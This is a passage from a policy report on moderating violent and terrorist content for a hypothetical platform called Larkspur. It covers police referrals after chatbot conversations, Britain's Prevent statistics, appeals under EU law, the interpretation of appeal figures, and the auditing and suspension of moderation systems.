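Reporting earlier lets the police combine the company's evidence with their own. A violent fantasy may be weak evidence on its own, but officers may know that the person has just bought a gun or that a school has complained about him. Closing an account does little to reduce the danger, because the user can open another one, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

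Potential victims can also supply evidence that reviewers lack. An unnamed woman has sued OpenAI over a stalker's use of ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* reports her claim that OpenAI's software had flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company restored it after human review. She complained to OpenAI in November 2025. Police later arrested him, and the charges include communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her account is accurate, OpenAI should have reviewed his account again after her complaint.

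The main argument against earlier reporting is that it would harm many innocent people. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family. Futurism raised the danger of "swatting", in which someone poses as another person and makes violent threats so that the police raid the victim's home. Referrals can also mislead officers if they leave out the chatbot's replies, because a chatbot that plays along can steer a conversation towards violence. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer says OpenAI handed over only what his client had typed.

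Privacy is a separate objection. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, argues that a conversation with a chatbot is more like a private message than a public post. An earlier Canadian bill exempted private messaging and mostly did not require companies to search for harmful content. A duty to report dangerous chats would almost inevitably require companies to monitor them. OpenAI already scans conversations, so the added intrusion there is telling the police, but a legal duty would also make companies that don't scan start doing so.

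In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) adds that reporting every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users are preparing attacks. If it refers them all, the police get 2,000 names for each attacker. If better criteria cut the list to 800 names, including four of the five attackers, the police still get 200 names for each one. These figures are invented, but attackers are certainly rare.

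Much of this conflict comes from using a single threshold for every kind of report. A company needs a high threshold for an emergency call, which may bring armed officers within minutes. It can use a lower one for a report to a specialist police unit that checks its records before deciding whether to contact anyone. This kind of report suits a threat that is credible but not imminent, which is roughly what some OpenAI employees thought they were reading in June 2025. Innocent users still lose some privacy under the lower threshold, and it works only if the unit has enough staff and doesn't treat every report as grounds for a visit.

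A report that passes from California through the FBI to another country's ministry may arrive too late in an emergency. O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, and Larkspur should arrange its own direct contacts in each country where it has many users.

### Lawsuits and Canada's proposed law

British Columbia filed its lawsuit in California on 21 September 2026. It wants OpenAI to change ChatGPT and to pay costs that include a replacement school, Tom's Hardware reports. The province also disputes the company's privacy defence. OpenAI held the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed but did not require it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

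Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 related claims. OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss the lawsuits from victims and families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Bruno points out that the claims have not established legal responsibility and that nobody can be certain a report would have prevented the attack. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have even more reason to refer people in doubtful cases.

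Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. Bruno explains that it would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful outputs, including encouragement of violence, and to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help. Companies would also have to publish safety plans. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill may affect. CNA reports that, according to officials, the bill could take a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up. On that timetable the regulator would not be ready before late 2028, so companies will have to set their own thresholds for some time.

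### What happens to referrals in Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent, the British government's programme to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, offers an alternative to criminal investigation and has years of data on referrals. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), a teacher, a doctor or a relative can refer someone to the police without creating a criminal record. Specialist officers assess the person and may pass the case to Channel, a local panel that includes health, education and social services. Channel can offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and careers. The person has to consent, or a parent does if the person is under 18.

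Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) gives figures for England and Wales in the year to March 2025:

| Stage | Number | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 8,778 | 100% |
| Closed before a panel discussed them | 6,999 | 80% |
| Of those, directed to other services | 4,363 | 50% |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 | 20% |
| Adopted as a Channel case | 1,472 | 17% |
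| Consent to support recorded | 767 | 9% |

Most of the rise in the share adopted, from 7% the year before, comes from a change in counting. The Home Office used to count a case as adopted when the person consented, and now counts it when the panel decides. The 9% who consented match the average adoption rate under the earlier method.

More recent figures are similar. Referrals to Prevent reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*. ASIS International, a security industry association, reports that panels adopted 1,810 cases in that period, about 18% of the number of referrals.

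Police and panels decline cases for very different reasons, so the referrals they declined were not all mistaken, and these figures should not be read as a precision of 17% or 18%. Half of all referrals in the year to March 2025 led to another service, usually education, health or the local council. The person who made such a referral may have been wrong about radicalisation but right that a child needed help. Some people were already receiving support through Prevent. Others were too dangerous for a voluntary programme, so the police handled their cases separately.

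The police can also reject a case that they should have taken. A school referred a teenager to Prevent three times, and the police turned him away each time, before he murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024. Adoption doesn't prove that a referral was correct either, because panels adopt some cases only to assess them further.

Many referrals may still have been unnecessary, and police examined someone's life in each one. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of the total. A researcher told UK Parliament that teachers are frightened of missing a case because the consequences could be great.

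People like the Tumbler Ridge attacker are especially hard to classify. In the year to September 2025, 8% of Prevent referrals concerned people with no clear ideology but a fascination with extreme violence or mass killings. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police disagree about when such people should qualify for Channel. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) says that the Independent Prevent Commissioner, who oversees Prevent, has recommended that it stay open to them. A company that has only a conversation should be modest about its own threshold, since specialists who can consult schools and doctors have not agreed on one.

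### Offering help instead of calling the police

ChatGPT directs distressed users to local crisis services and encourages them to contact someone they trust. If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. In April 2026, the company announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact. Its statement includes no evidence on how often any of these measures leads someone to accept help, or whether they reduce violence.

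A banned user may never see the helpline message, so Larkspur should put it in the account closure notice. An alert to a relative may reach the intended victim. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother and half-brother first, and the Brazilian farmer allegedly talked about killing his son. So before contacting a relative, a reviewer has to check whether the user has expressed anger towards that person.

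OpenAI also treats self-harm differently from threats to others. In 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. That is sensible when the person endangers nobody else, but some people want to kill others and then themselves, so reviewers need to check for both risks.

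Channel has been tried far more widely than these tools, but the evidence for it is also limited. Of 1,123 people whose Channel cases closed, 949 left with no further radicalisation concerns. There was no comparison group, and some of the 949 may never have been at risk. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that the programme helps people who receive support, but noted that it is hard to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism.

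About 45% of people who were offered Channel support and whose answer is known did not consent. In those cases, the police manage any remaining terrorism risk. A platform has no such fallback, so it can offer voluntary help to a troubled person with no apparent plan, but it can't rely on that offer alone to respond to a credible threat. The Home Office is testing ways to identify people at risk online and refer them, which might eventually give British platforms an option between suggesting a helpline and making an emergency call.

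### A decision table for Larkspur

Larkspur's reviewers could consider five things before deciding:

- **Specificity:** whether the person names a target, place, time or method
- **Capability:** signs that the person has a weapon, or can get one, and can reach the target
- **Urgency:** how soon the violence might happen
- **Context:** whether the post is fiction, news or a joke, and whether there are earlier threats, reports from a victim or signs of distress
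- **Confidence:** how sure the reviewer is of the meaning and of who wrote it

A threat that names a target and a time tonight justifies an emergency call even if nobody knows whether the person owns a weapon, so reviewers should not add up warning signs into a single score. The specialist on duty should be able to make an emergency call alone, but a less urgent referral should need a second specialist's agreement. Every referral should include the surrounding conversation, any chatbot replies and a plain statement of what Larkspur does not know.

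| Case | Specificity | Capability | Urgency | Context | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user posts a chapter about an attack on a station | Fictional target | None shown | None | Years of published fiction | High | No action |
| A user praises a past massacre | No target | None shown | None | Repeated rule-breaking, no sign of a plan | High | Remove the posts or close the account; no referral |
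| A teenager often writes that everyone at school deserves to die | A school, but no plan | Unknown | No date | Distress and talk of suicide | Medium | Offer crisis support now; a specialist reviews the case the same day |
| A user posts a school map and pictures of himself with a gun, and calls it role play | Named school | Apparent access to a gun | No date | Detailed rehearsal | Medium, since it may be fantasy | Refer to a specialist police unit the same day and include the role-play claim |
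| A user threatens a synagogue on Saturday and says he has a rifle | Target and time | Claimed | Days or hours | Earlier threats | High | Call the emergency police contact immediately |
| A new account in a named man's identity threatens to shoot his neighbours tonight | Target and time | Claimed | Hours | No history, and a profile copied from elsewhere | Low about the author | Call immediately and warn that someone may be impersonating him |

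The school map case closely resembles the Texas teenager's case, which OpenAI decided not to refer. In the table, the school map case is one to refer, because the map and the gun are evidence about the world outside the conversation, and the police or the school can check them.

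## Handling appeals and reading what reversals show

Although Larkspur cannot undo a police visit, it can restore a post or reopen an account once it learns of a mistake. The person whose post was removed is the most likely to notice the mistake, and an appeal lets them report it. Counts of successful appeals are among the few public figures on how often these systems make mistakes, but they are easy to misread.

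### From notice to restoration

Suppose a Syrian human rights group posts a video of a bombed market. A militant group's logo appears in one corner, because its members filmed the scene. Larkspur's classifier flags the video, and a reviewer takes it for propaganda and removes it. A working appeal would then go as follows:

1. Larkspur tells the human rights group at once which video it removed, under which rule and whether software flagged it, with a link to the appeal form.
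2. The notice gives a reason that the group can answer. "The video carries a listed organisation's logo and has no commentary" invites a useful reply, whereas "dangerous content" does not.
3. Larkspur keeps the video, the caption, the comments, the machine's score and the first reviewer's note, since nobody can judge the appeal without them.
4. The group explains why it posted the video and attaches any evidence.
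5. A new reviewer who speaks the language decides without seeing the first verdict and writes down a reason.
6. If the appeal succeeds, Larkspur restores the video at its original address and cancels any penalty on the account.
7. Staff look for other effects of the same mistake. If they had put the video's fingerprint on a block list, they withdraw it, alert any company they shared it with and restore the other copies it blocked, without waiting for each user to appeal. They also correct the label in the training data.

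Platforms can easily fail to give users a chance to explain their posts when they appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta rejected any suggestion that it had broken the law and said it had changed its appeals process, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). A second reviewer who learns nothing new is likely to repeat the first decision, particularly when the missing information is who posted a video and why.

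### Complaint duties in two EU laws

Article 10 of the European Union's Terrorist Content Online Regulation gives users a right to complain when a platform removes their content through the "specific measures" required of platforms "exposed to terrorist content". O'Keefe reports in *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* that Ireland's media regulator had placed Instagram, TikTok, X, Facebook, Pinterest and WhatsApp in this category by October 2025. The Digital Services Act (DSA; Council of the EU, 2022) covers many more decisions.

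| | Terrorist Content Online Regulation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a user can contest | Removals that result from specific measures | Removals, reduced visibility, account suspensions, loss of advertising income, and refusals to remove reported content |
| Time to complain | The regulation sets no period | At least six months |
| Time to answer | Two weeks | "Without undue delay" |
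| Reasons | On request after a removal, and always when the platform rejects a complaint | With the removal and with the answer to the complaint |
| Human involvement | Human oversight and verification as a safeguard on technical tools | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform cannot rely solely on automated means |
| Exemptions | None for small companies | Most micro and small companies |

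A successful complaint under the regulation does not always restore the post, because a platform may agree that a video is not terrorist content but still keep it offline under its own terms.

Users also cannot use the Article 10 complaint when an authority ordered the removal. They have to go to court in the country that issued the order. If the platform is based in a different country, the user can instead ask the authority there to check the order, but only within 48 hours of receiving the reasons or a copy of the order from the platform. The authority has 72 hours to answer. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the platform must restore the content immediately.

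An authority can also forbid the platform to tell the user about the removal for six weeks, and then for another six, if public security requires it. The platform must preserve the removed material for only six months, so nearly half of that time may pass before the user learns what happened. A court or authority can ask for longer preservation, but only for proceedings already under way.

Authorities also send platforms non-binding requests to remove content. Germany's federal police issued removal orders in 245 cases in 2025, down from 482 the year before. *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, attributes the drop to companies increasingly removing material after a request, before an order was necessary. This affects users' rights because a removal after a request is formally the company's own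 decision. The user therefore complains to the company, and the authority that made the request may never have to defend its view in court.

### Whether a person must read every complaint

The DSA's wording, "not solely on the basis of automated means", leaves some doubt about how much a person has to do. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that a person does not have to review every complaint. They rely on a recital that requires human review of complaint-handling "systems" and does not mention individual complaints.

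Griffin and Stallman also think that reading every complaint would be a mistake. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked moderators given more cases will tend to approve whatever the software decided. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts who examine representative samples and correct the causes of errors, including faulty entries in hash databases. But they think people who lose a whole account should generally be able to reach a person.

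Their reading of the law is plausible, and correcting a fingerprint does more good than restoring one of the thousand posts it blocked. But a sample helps the Syrian group only if it includes the group's video or one removed for the same reason. The group's appeal also contains information that an expert examining only the video would not have.

The objection about volume is much weaker for terrorist content than for YouTube comments. X's *TERREG Report 2025* counts 4,351 complaints in the EU that year under its policy on violent and hateful entities, or about 12 a day. At ten minutes each, they would take about 725 hours, less than half a year's work for one person, although X would need several people to cover the languages. Larkspur can have a person decide every appeal about terrorist content or a closed account, and keep sampling appeals about spam. That person needs enough time and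 authority to disagree, because Green's objection to rules against "solely" automated decisions applies here too.

### What appeal figures show about terrorist content

The regulation requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received about terrorist content and how many items they restored, but the categories vary between companies. X counts complaints under a policy that also covers hateful groups, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* combines terrorism with organised hate. The German regulator's figures are narrower and include the number of removals, so readers can calculate complaints per removal, restorations per complaint and restorations per removal.

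| Ratio | Hosting companies in Germany, 2025 | X in the EU, 2025 | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints as a share of removals | 42 of 10,562 (0.4%) | X does not publish the number of removals | A low share may mean accurate removals, or an appeal that people cannot find or do not trust |
| Share of complaints that succeeded | 7 of 42 (17%) | 450 of 4,351 (10%) | It describes only the people who complained, and it counts a repeated mistake as a correct decision |
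| Restorations as a share of removals | 7 of 10,562 (0.07%) | X does not publish the number of removals | It is a minimum for the error rate, provided the restorations were right |

The German companies made seven mistakes if every uncontested removal was correct, and about 1,760 if uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones. The published figures cannot narrow this range, and the true number could be above 1,760 because reviewers may have rejected some valid complaints.

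People who appeal differ from those who don't. People who know their post broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which raises the success rate. Organised supporters of a banned group may appeal in bulk, which lowers it. Others never see the notice, have already lost their account, or would rather not draw attention to themselves after a company has called their post terrorist. FRA identifies practical obstacles to using the remedies and limited incentives to try. An appeal over a news report may no longer be worth the effort if it takes three weeks to succeed.

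The gap between 17% and 10% does not show that X removes content more accurately than the German companies, or that X's reviewers are worse at correcting mistakes. A platform would report an appeal success rate of zero if it never made a mistake, but also if its second reviewers confirmed every removal.

Orders from authorities can also be wrong, and outside review sometimes reverses a removal. In 2025, X acted on 15 removal orders and restored content in six cases after administrative or judicial review. The six cases may concern earlier orders, so dividing six by 15 would give a misleading reversal rate.

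### TikTok's 2.4%

Most platform reports cover all rules together, so TikTok's EU figures for July to December 2025 are useful mainly for showing scale. TikTok removed about 112 million items, and automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That makes about 105 million automated removals. Social Media Today quotes the company's claim that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If the other 2.4% were wrong, the software mistakenly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

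TikTok calls this a high degree of precision, but it is unclear from "confirmed as correct" how it measured precision. If staff rechecked a random sample of removals, 2.4% is a fair estimate of the error rate, apart from the staff's own mistakes. If TikTok counted a removal as correct unless somebody successfully appealed it, the error rate is at least 2.4%.

The company's worldwide figures are a reason for caution. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos between July and September 2025 and reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the next quarter it removed 175.3 million and reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Over the two quarters, reinstatements equalled about 4.6% of removals, nearly twice the EU error rate. The percentages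 are not directly comparable, because the worldwide one covers only videos, includes removals by people and may count some reinstated videos that TikTok had removed in an earlier quarter.

Neither percentage measures accuracy on terrorist content. According to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, the EU total includes advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. The main reasons for removal were regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes. A system that is excellent at finding vape advertisements can still be poor at telling an Arabic news report from propaganda. An average across all policies could easily hide an error rate as high as the one for Arabic posts in Facebook's leaked documents.

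Trends are also hard to read when a company changes what it counts. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% and just over 27 million removals for the first half of 2025. The fall to 97.6% may reflect worse decisions or just the wider range of material in the later total.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions about content and accounts in two years. This is good evidence that complaints achieve something, but it also means that platforms came to regard almost 50 million of their decisions as wrong. An error rate cannot be calculated from this figure without the total number of decisions they made.

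### Cases that users win because the platform sends nothing

A user in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, usually for free. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that it decided 10,285 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and that users won 88% of them.

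| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user won by default, because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| The Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Appeals Centre Europe gives a platform 30 days to send the disputed content. If the platform sends nothing, the Centre may decide for the user without having seen the post. The Centre's first *Transparency Report* (2025) justifies this by the platforms' duty to engage constructively. The rule is a reasonable penalty for silence, since a platform could otherwise defeat every dispute by ignoring it, but a default decision for the user is not evidence that the platform was wrong. In the 2,907 disputes where the Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

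Even the 59% is a poor measure of wrongful removal, because nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned reported hate speech that platforms had left up, many of them sent in by campaign groups. Where a platform had removed a post and the Centre could see it, the Centre overturned 52% of the decisions. For removals under policies on dangerous organisations, the closest category to terrorism, it overturned 22 of 36. It also overturned nine of 21 decisions to leave such material up, so the errors went in both directions. With only 36 removals, the true overturn rate for similar disputes could plausibly be between 45% and 75%, and people who pursue a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most.

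Most of the default wins come from account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those. It says platforms sometimes reply that they cannot locate the post, or send only the text of the user's profile. Privacy has also been an obstacle. In 2025 a YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the Centre have since signed an agreement. But a company that cannot find the post for which it closed an account cannot review its own decision either, so Larkspur should count every such case as a failure of its records.

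Winning a dispute does not guarantee a remedy. In one case, a Romanian TikTok user lost an account over a post that the Centre found did not break the hate speech rule. TikTok followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike, but platforms do not consistently tell the Centre what they do after its decisions. According to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026), another body, User Rights, found 84.4% of the platform decisions it examined unjustified and reports an "effectiveness rate" of 64.9%. That rate includes cases in which the platform had nothing to change because User Rights agreed with it. To estimate the chance of getting a post back, a user needs the share of successful disputes that ended in restoration.

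### A rule that reviewers applied correctly

Meta's former rule on the word *shaheed* produced wrongful removals that appeals could not correct. The company removed any post that used the word for a person on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated the word as praise regardless of context. *Shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as civilians in war, and journalists may use it to show respect for the dead.

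At Meta's request, the Oversight Board published an advisory opinion in March 2024. It found that the word "shaheed" had led to more removals than any other single word or phrase on Meta's platforms, and that the blanket rule was disproportionate. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. Later that year Meta said it would adopt this approach because its assessment suggested that these signs captured the most harmful posts.

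Under the old rule, if a newspaper appealed against the removal of a report that called a dead commander *shaheed*, a careful second reviewer would uphold the removal because the rule required it. Every similar appeal would end the same way, and each would be recorded in the statistics as a correct decision. A classifier that learned this rule could achieve a precision close to 100%, because precision measures agreement with the rule, not whether the rule is good.

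The new approach will miss some real praise, such as a post that calls a bomber *shaheed* next to a smiling portrait. That seems acceptable for a word with so many ordinary uses, especially as Meta can still remove the post if other words in it glorify the attack.

Larkspur can detect a bad rule by studying the appeals it rejects. Reviewers could have a third option besides "uphold" and "restore", for recording that a removal follows the rule but seems wrong. If those cases cluster around one word, symbol or fingerprint, the people who write the rules should examine it. When they change a rule, Larkspur should search the removed posts it has kept and restore any that the new version allows, because most affected users will never have appealed.

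### When the removed post is evidence

Videos of war crimes often look like terrorist propaganda, and sometimes the perpetrators filmed them. In 2017 YouTube's automated system removed large numbers of videos that documented the war in Syria. The company restored some of them after monitoring groups complained. Three years later, the campaign group Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 online posts that it had cited in its own reports and found that 619, or 11%, were no longer available. The count measures how much evidence disappeared after investigators had found it, not how many removals were mistaken, since a platform may have had good reason to hide a gruesome video from the public. It also excludes videos that software blocked before any investigator saw them, which nobody can count.

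Appeals are a poor safeguard for this material because they depend on the uploader, who may have fled, lost access to the account or died. The EU regulation helps only a little. Its exemption for journalism and research works only if the platform recognises the purpose. Its six-month preservation period is meant for complaints, legal reviews and terrorism investigations, and it does not mention war crimes, which courts may take many years to try.

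Larkspur should therefore decide separately whether the public may see a video and whether to preserve it. When the law allows graphic footage to stay up, Larkspur could hide it behind a warning. When it has to remove a video that appears to document an attack on civilians, it could offer the uploader a copy and explain how to reach a human rights archive, unless an authority has lawfully forbidden it to notify the uploader. Its lawyers would have to settle beforehand how long Larkspur may keep such footage and who may request it, because six months is too short for them to start after an investigator calls.

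## Auditing the system and stopping it when it fails

Appeals uncover only the mistakes that somebody notices and contests, and nobody appeals when the system misses a threat or a reviewer dismisses one. Larkspur therefore has to look for errors itself at every stage. Its pre-launch tests are a starting point, but posts, staff and software all change afterwards.

| What to measure | How | Main weakness |
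|---|---|---|
| False flags | Experts judge a random sample of flagged posts without seeing the scores | Experts disagree about hard posts |
| Missed material | Staff check samples of unflagged posts and follow up outside reports | True cases are too rare for random sampling alone |
| Catch rate and wrongful clearance rate | Seeded items and blind second review | Reviewers may recognise the test items |
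| Delay | Software logs when a post went up, when the system flagged it, when a reviewer opened it and when they decided | A single total mixes waiting time with review time |
| Gaps between languages and groups | Staff repeat every measure for each one | Samples become small |
| Harm after action | Staff count the hours lawful posts stayed down, the penalties left on accounts and the results of police referrals | Police may not report back |

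### Testing reviewers with seeded items

A seeded item is a test case with a known answer that staff place in reviewers' ordinary work. Larkspur can take posts that the classifier flagged but experts have confirmed are lawful, and add copies to the queue a few at a time. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which posts are tests. Their verdicts on the copies should not affect the original posts.

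If reviewers reject 150 of 200 seeded false positives, their catch rate is 75%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from one test to the next, is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the catch rate, from roughly 69% to 81%. With 250 false flags a day, as in the worked example, and one reviewer deciding each case, that range means between 48 and 78 innocent videos would come down every day.

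This calculation assumes 200 separate judgements. If three reviewers made most of them, or if the items were variations on a few posts, the real uncertainty is larger. It also grows quickly if Larkspur divides the items by language. With eight languages, each would have only 25 items and a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so Larkspur needs a full-sized test for each language it wants to assess.

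The test must include correct flags as well as false ones, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would catch all the false ones. If reviewers dismiss 10 of 200 seeded correct flags, their wrongful clearance rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%.

Seeded items become outdated, and reviewers start to recognise them. Blind second review avoids this by using real cases. Staff draw a random sample of removals and clearances, and a second reviewer judges each post without seeing the score or the first verdict. Experts then settle disagreements. They should also check some cases where both reviewers agreed, because the two may share a blind spot. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, describes how a shared blind spot can mislead an audit. If the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread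 a rule in the same way, measured precision goes up and successful appeals go down.

### When the experts disagree

The usual way to establish a correct answer is to have two experts judge a post separately and a third break any tie. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. Two of the researchers judged 2,000 posts as safe or unsafe and agreed on 91%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. It fell to 0.63 on 289 unlabelled posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labelled harmful. Agreement can therefore be high across a whole sample but much weaker on the difficult posts, which matter most in an audit.

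Suppose the experts were unanimous on 170 of Larkspur's 200 seeded items and split two to one on the other 30. Suppose also that reviewers rejected 140 of the unanimous items (82%) and 10 of the disputed ones (33%), which gives the same total of 150. If the outvoted experts were right, the 30 disputed flags were correct, and reviewers were wrong to reject 10 of them.

A larger sample cannot settle this, because the uncertainty comes from the rule. Larkspur should report clear and disputed items separately and keep the experts' votes. It should not penalise a reviewer for agreeing with one of its experts. Repeated disagreement among the experts over one phrase, like repeated escalations, suggests that the guidance is unclear.

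### Counting what the system missed

Suppose staff watch 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged videos and find no terrorist content. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the share of unflagged videos with terrorist content is 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.1%. In five million uploads, that is up to 5,000 misses. The classifier in the worked example missed six, and a sample of 3,000 has about a one in 280 chance of including any of them. Staff would have to watch nearly two million videos for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

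A more efficient method is to sample heavily where misses are likely and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and posts that were more likely to be chosen then count for less in the estimate. Larkspur could check 500 of the 5,000 unflagged videos that scored just below its threshold, and 2,500 of the rest. Each miss found in the first group would count as ten. If all six misses were in that group, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 47%.

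Sampling only near the threshold misses harmful content that scores far from it. Singh and colleagues found 36 harmful posts that Bluesky's system had missed, and ran them through the classifier using Bluesky's published rules. Twenty-two scored fairly close to a threshold. The other 14 did not, because the rules ignored the categories in which they scored highly. Larkspur therefore needs the 2,500 videos from further below the threshold, even though they will usually contain nothing harmful.

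Labelling mistakes are another danger. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples. Dobi and colleagues show that if one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model also wrongly marks one innocent post in 1,000, about half of the posts it marks as violations are innocent. At the base rate in the worked example, nearly all would be. An expert should therefore confirm every miss before Larkspur counts it.

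Reports from users, police and researchers can reveal misses that no sample would find. They are skewed towards public posts in widely spoken languages, since a group's supporters don't report its propaganda and few strangers see a private threat. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to harmful content. But reports provide a firm minimum for the number of misses. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform with one million correct removals and 140,000 confirmed misses cannot have a recall above about 88%, however few people report. The count must include removals made by every route, or this ceiling will be too low.

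After an attack, Larkspur should check whether the attacker used the service and, if so, how its system handled the attacker's posts. These reviews cover the misses with the worst consequences, but there are few such cases, and it is easy to overrate the warning signs in hindsight, as with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Larkspur can also test for misses by sending known cases through the live system. In England, University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to test Essex Police's live face recognition cameras during a deployment. According to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. Once its lawyers have approved the method, Larkspur could upload edited copies of known attack footage to test accounts hidden from users. The test would cover only the kinds of editing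 its staff had thought of.

### Deciding when to stop

Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition cameras because of the risk of bias, although the evidence was mixed. The Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the National Physical Laboratory also found the highest correct identification rate among Black men and the lowest among white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting false alerts would not have revealed this disparity, because it meant the system was more likely to miss a wanted white man, not that it wrongly flagged more people.

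The force last used the cameras on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the suspension in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit. By 20 March the force had revised its policies, updated the software and was preparing to use the cameras again, according to *BBC* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch's summary of a news report. The force believes the update corrected the bias. The updated algorithm needs its own test, because the earlier results apply to the previous version.

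Larkspur can make its own decision easier by setting conditions for suspension before it has any results:

- If the catch rate in a language is below 70%, staff switch the classifier off in that language.
- If a fingerprint blocks lawful material, the specialist on duty withdraws it within an hour and restores every copy.
- If successful appeals exceed 3% of a quarter's removals, reviewers stop removing posts flagged by the classifier until an investigation finds the cause.
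- If the system does anything its purpose statement forbids, the duty manager stops it completely.

The first condition also needs a rule for inconclusive results. The seeded test gave 75%, which passes, but the interval starts at 69%, so the true rate could be just below the limit. Larkspur should treat the test as unfinished and add 400 items, which would narrow the interval to about 3.5 points on either side. If it cannot complete the test within a month, it should suspend the classifier in that language.

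The appeals condition comes from Agarwal and colleagues. In their example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of one million removals after appeals. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes. The platform passes the limit once reversals exceed 30,000, even if other appeals are still pending. But a reversal count below the limit is only weak evidence that the platform kept its promise, because many people never appeal.

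With the classifier off, Larkspur would depend on users' reports to find new propaganda, so it should keep the block list running and reassign reviewers to those reports. The duty manager should be able to stop the system without anyone else's approval, but restarting it should require a new test and approval from someone outside the team.

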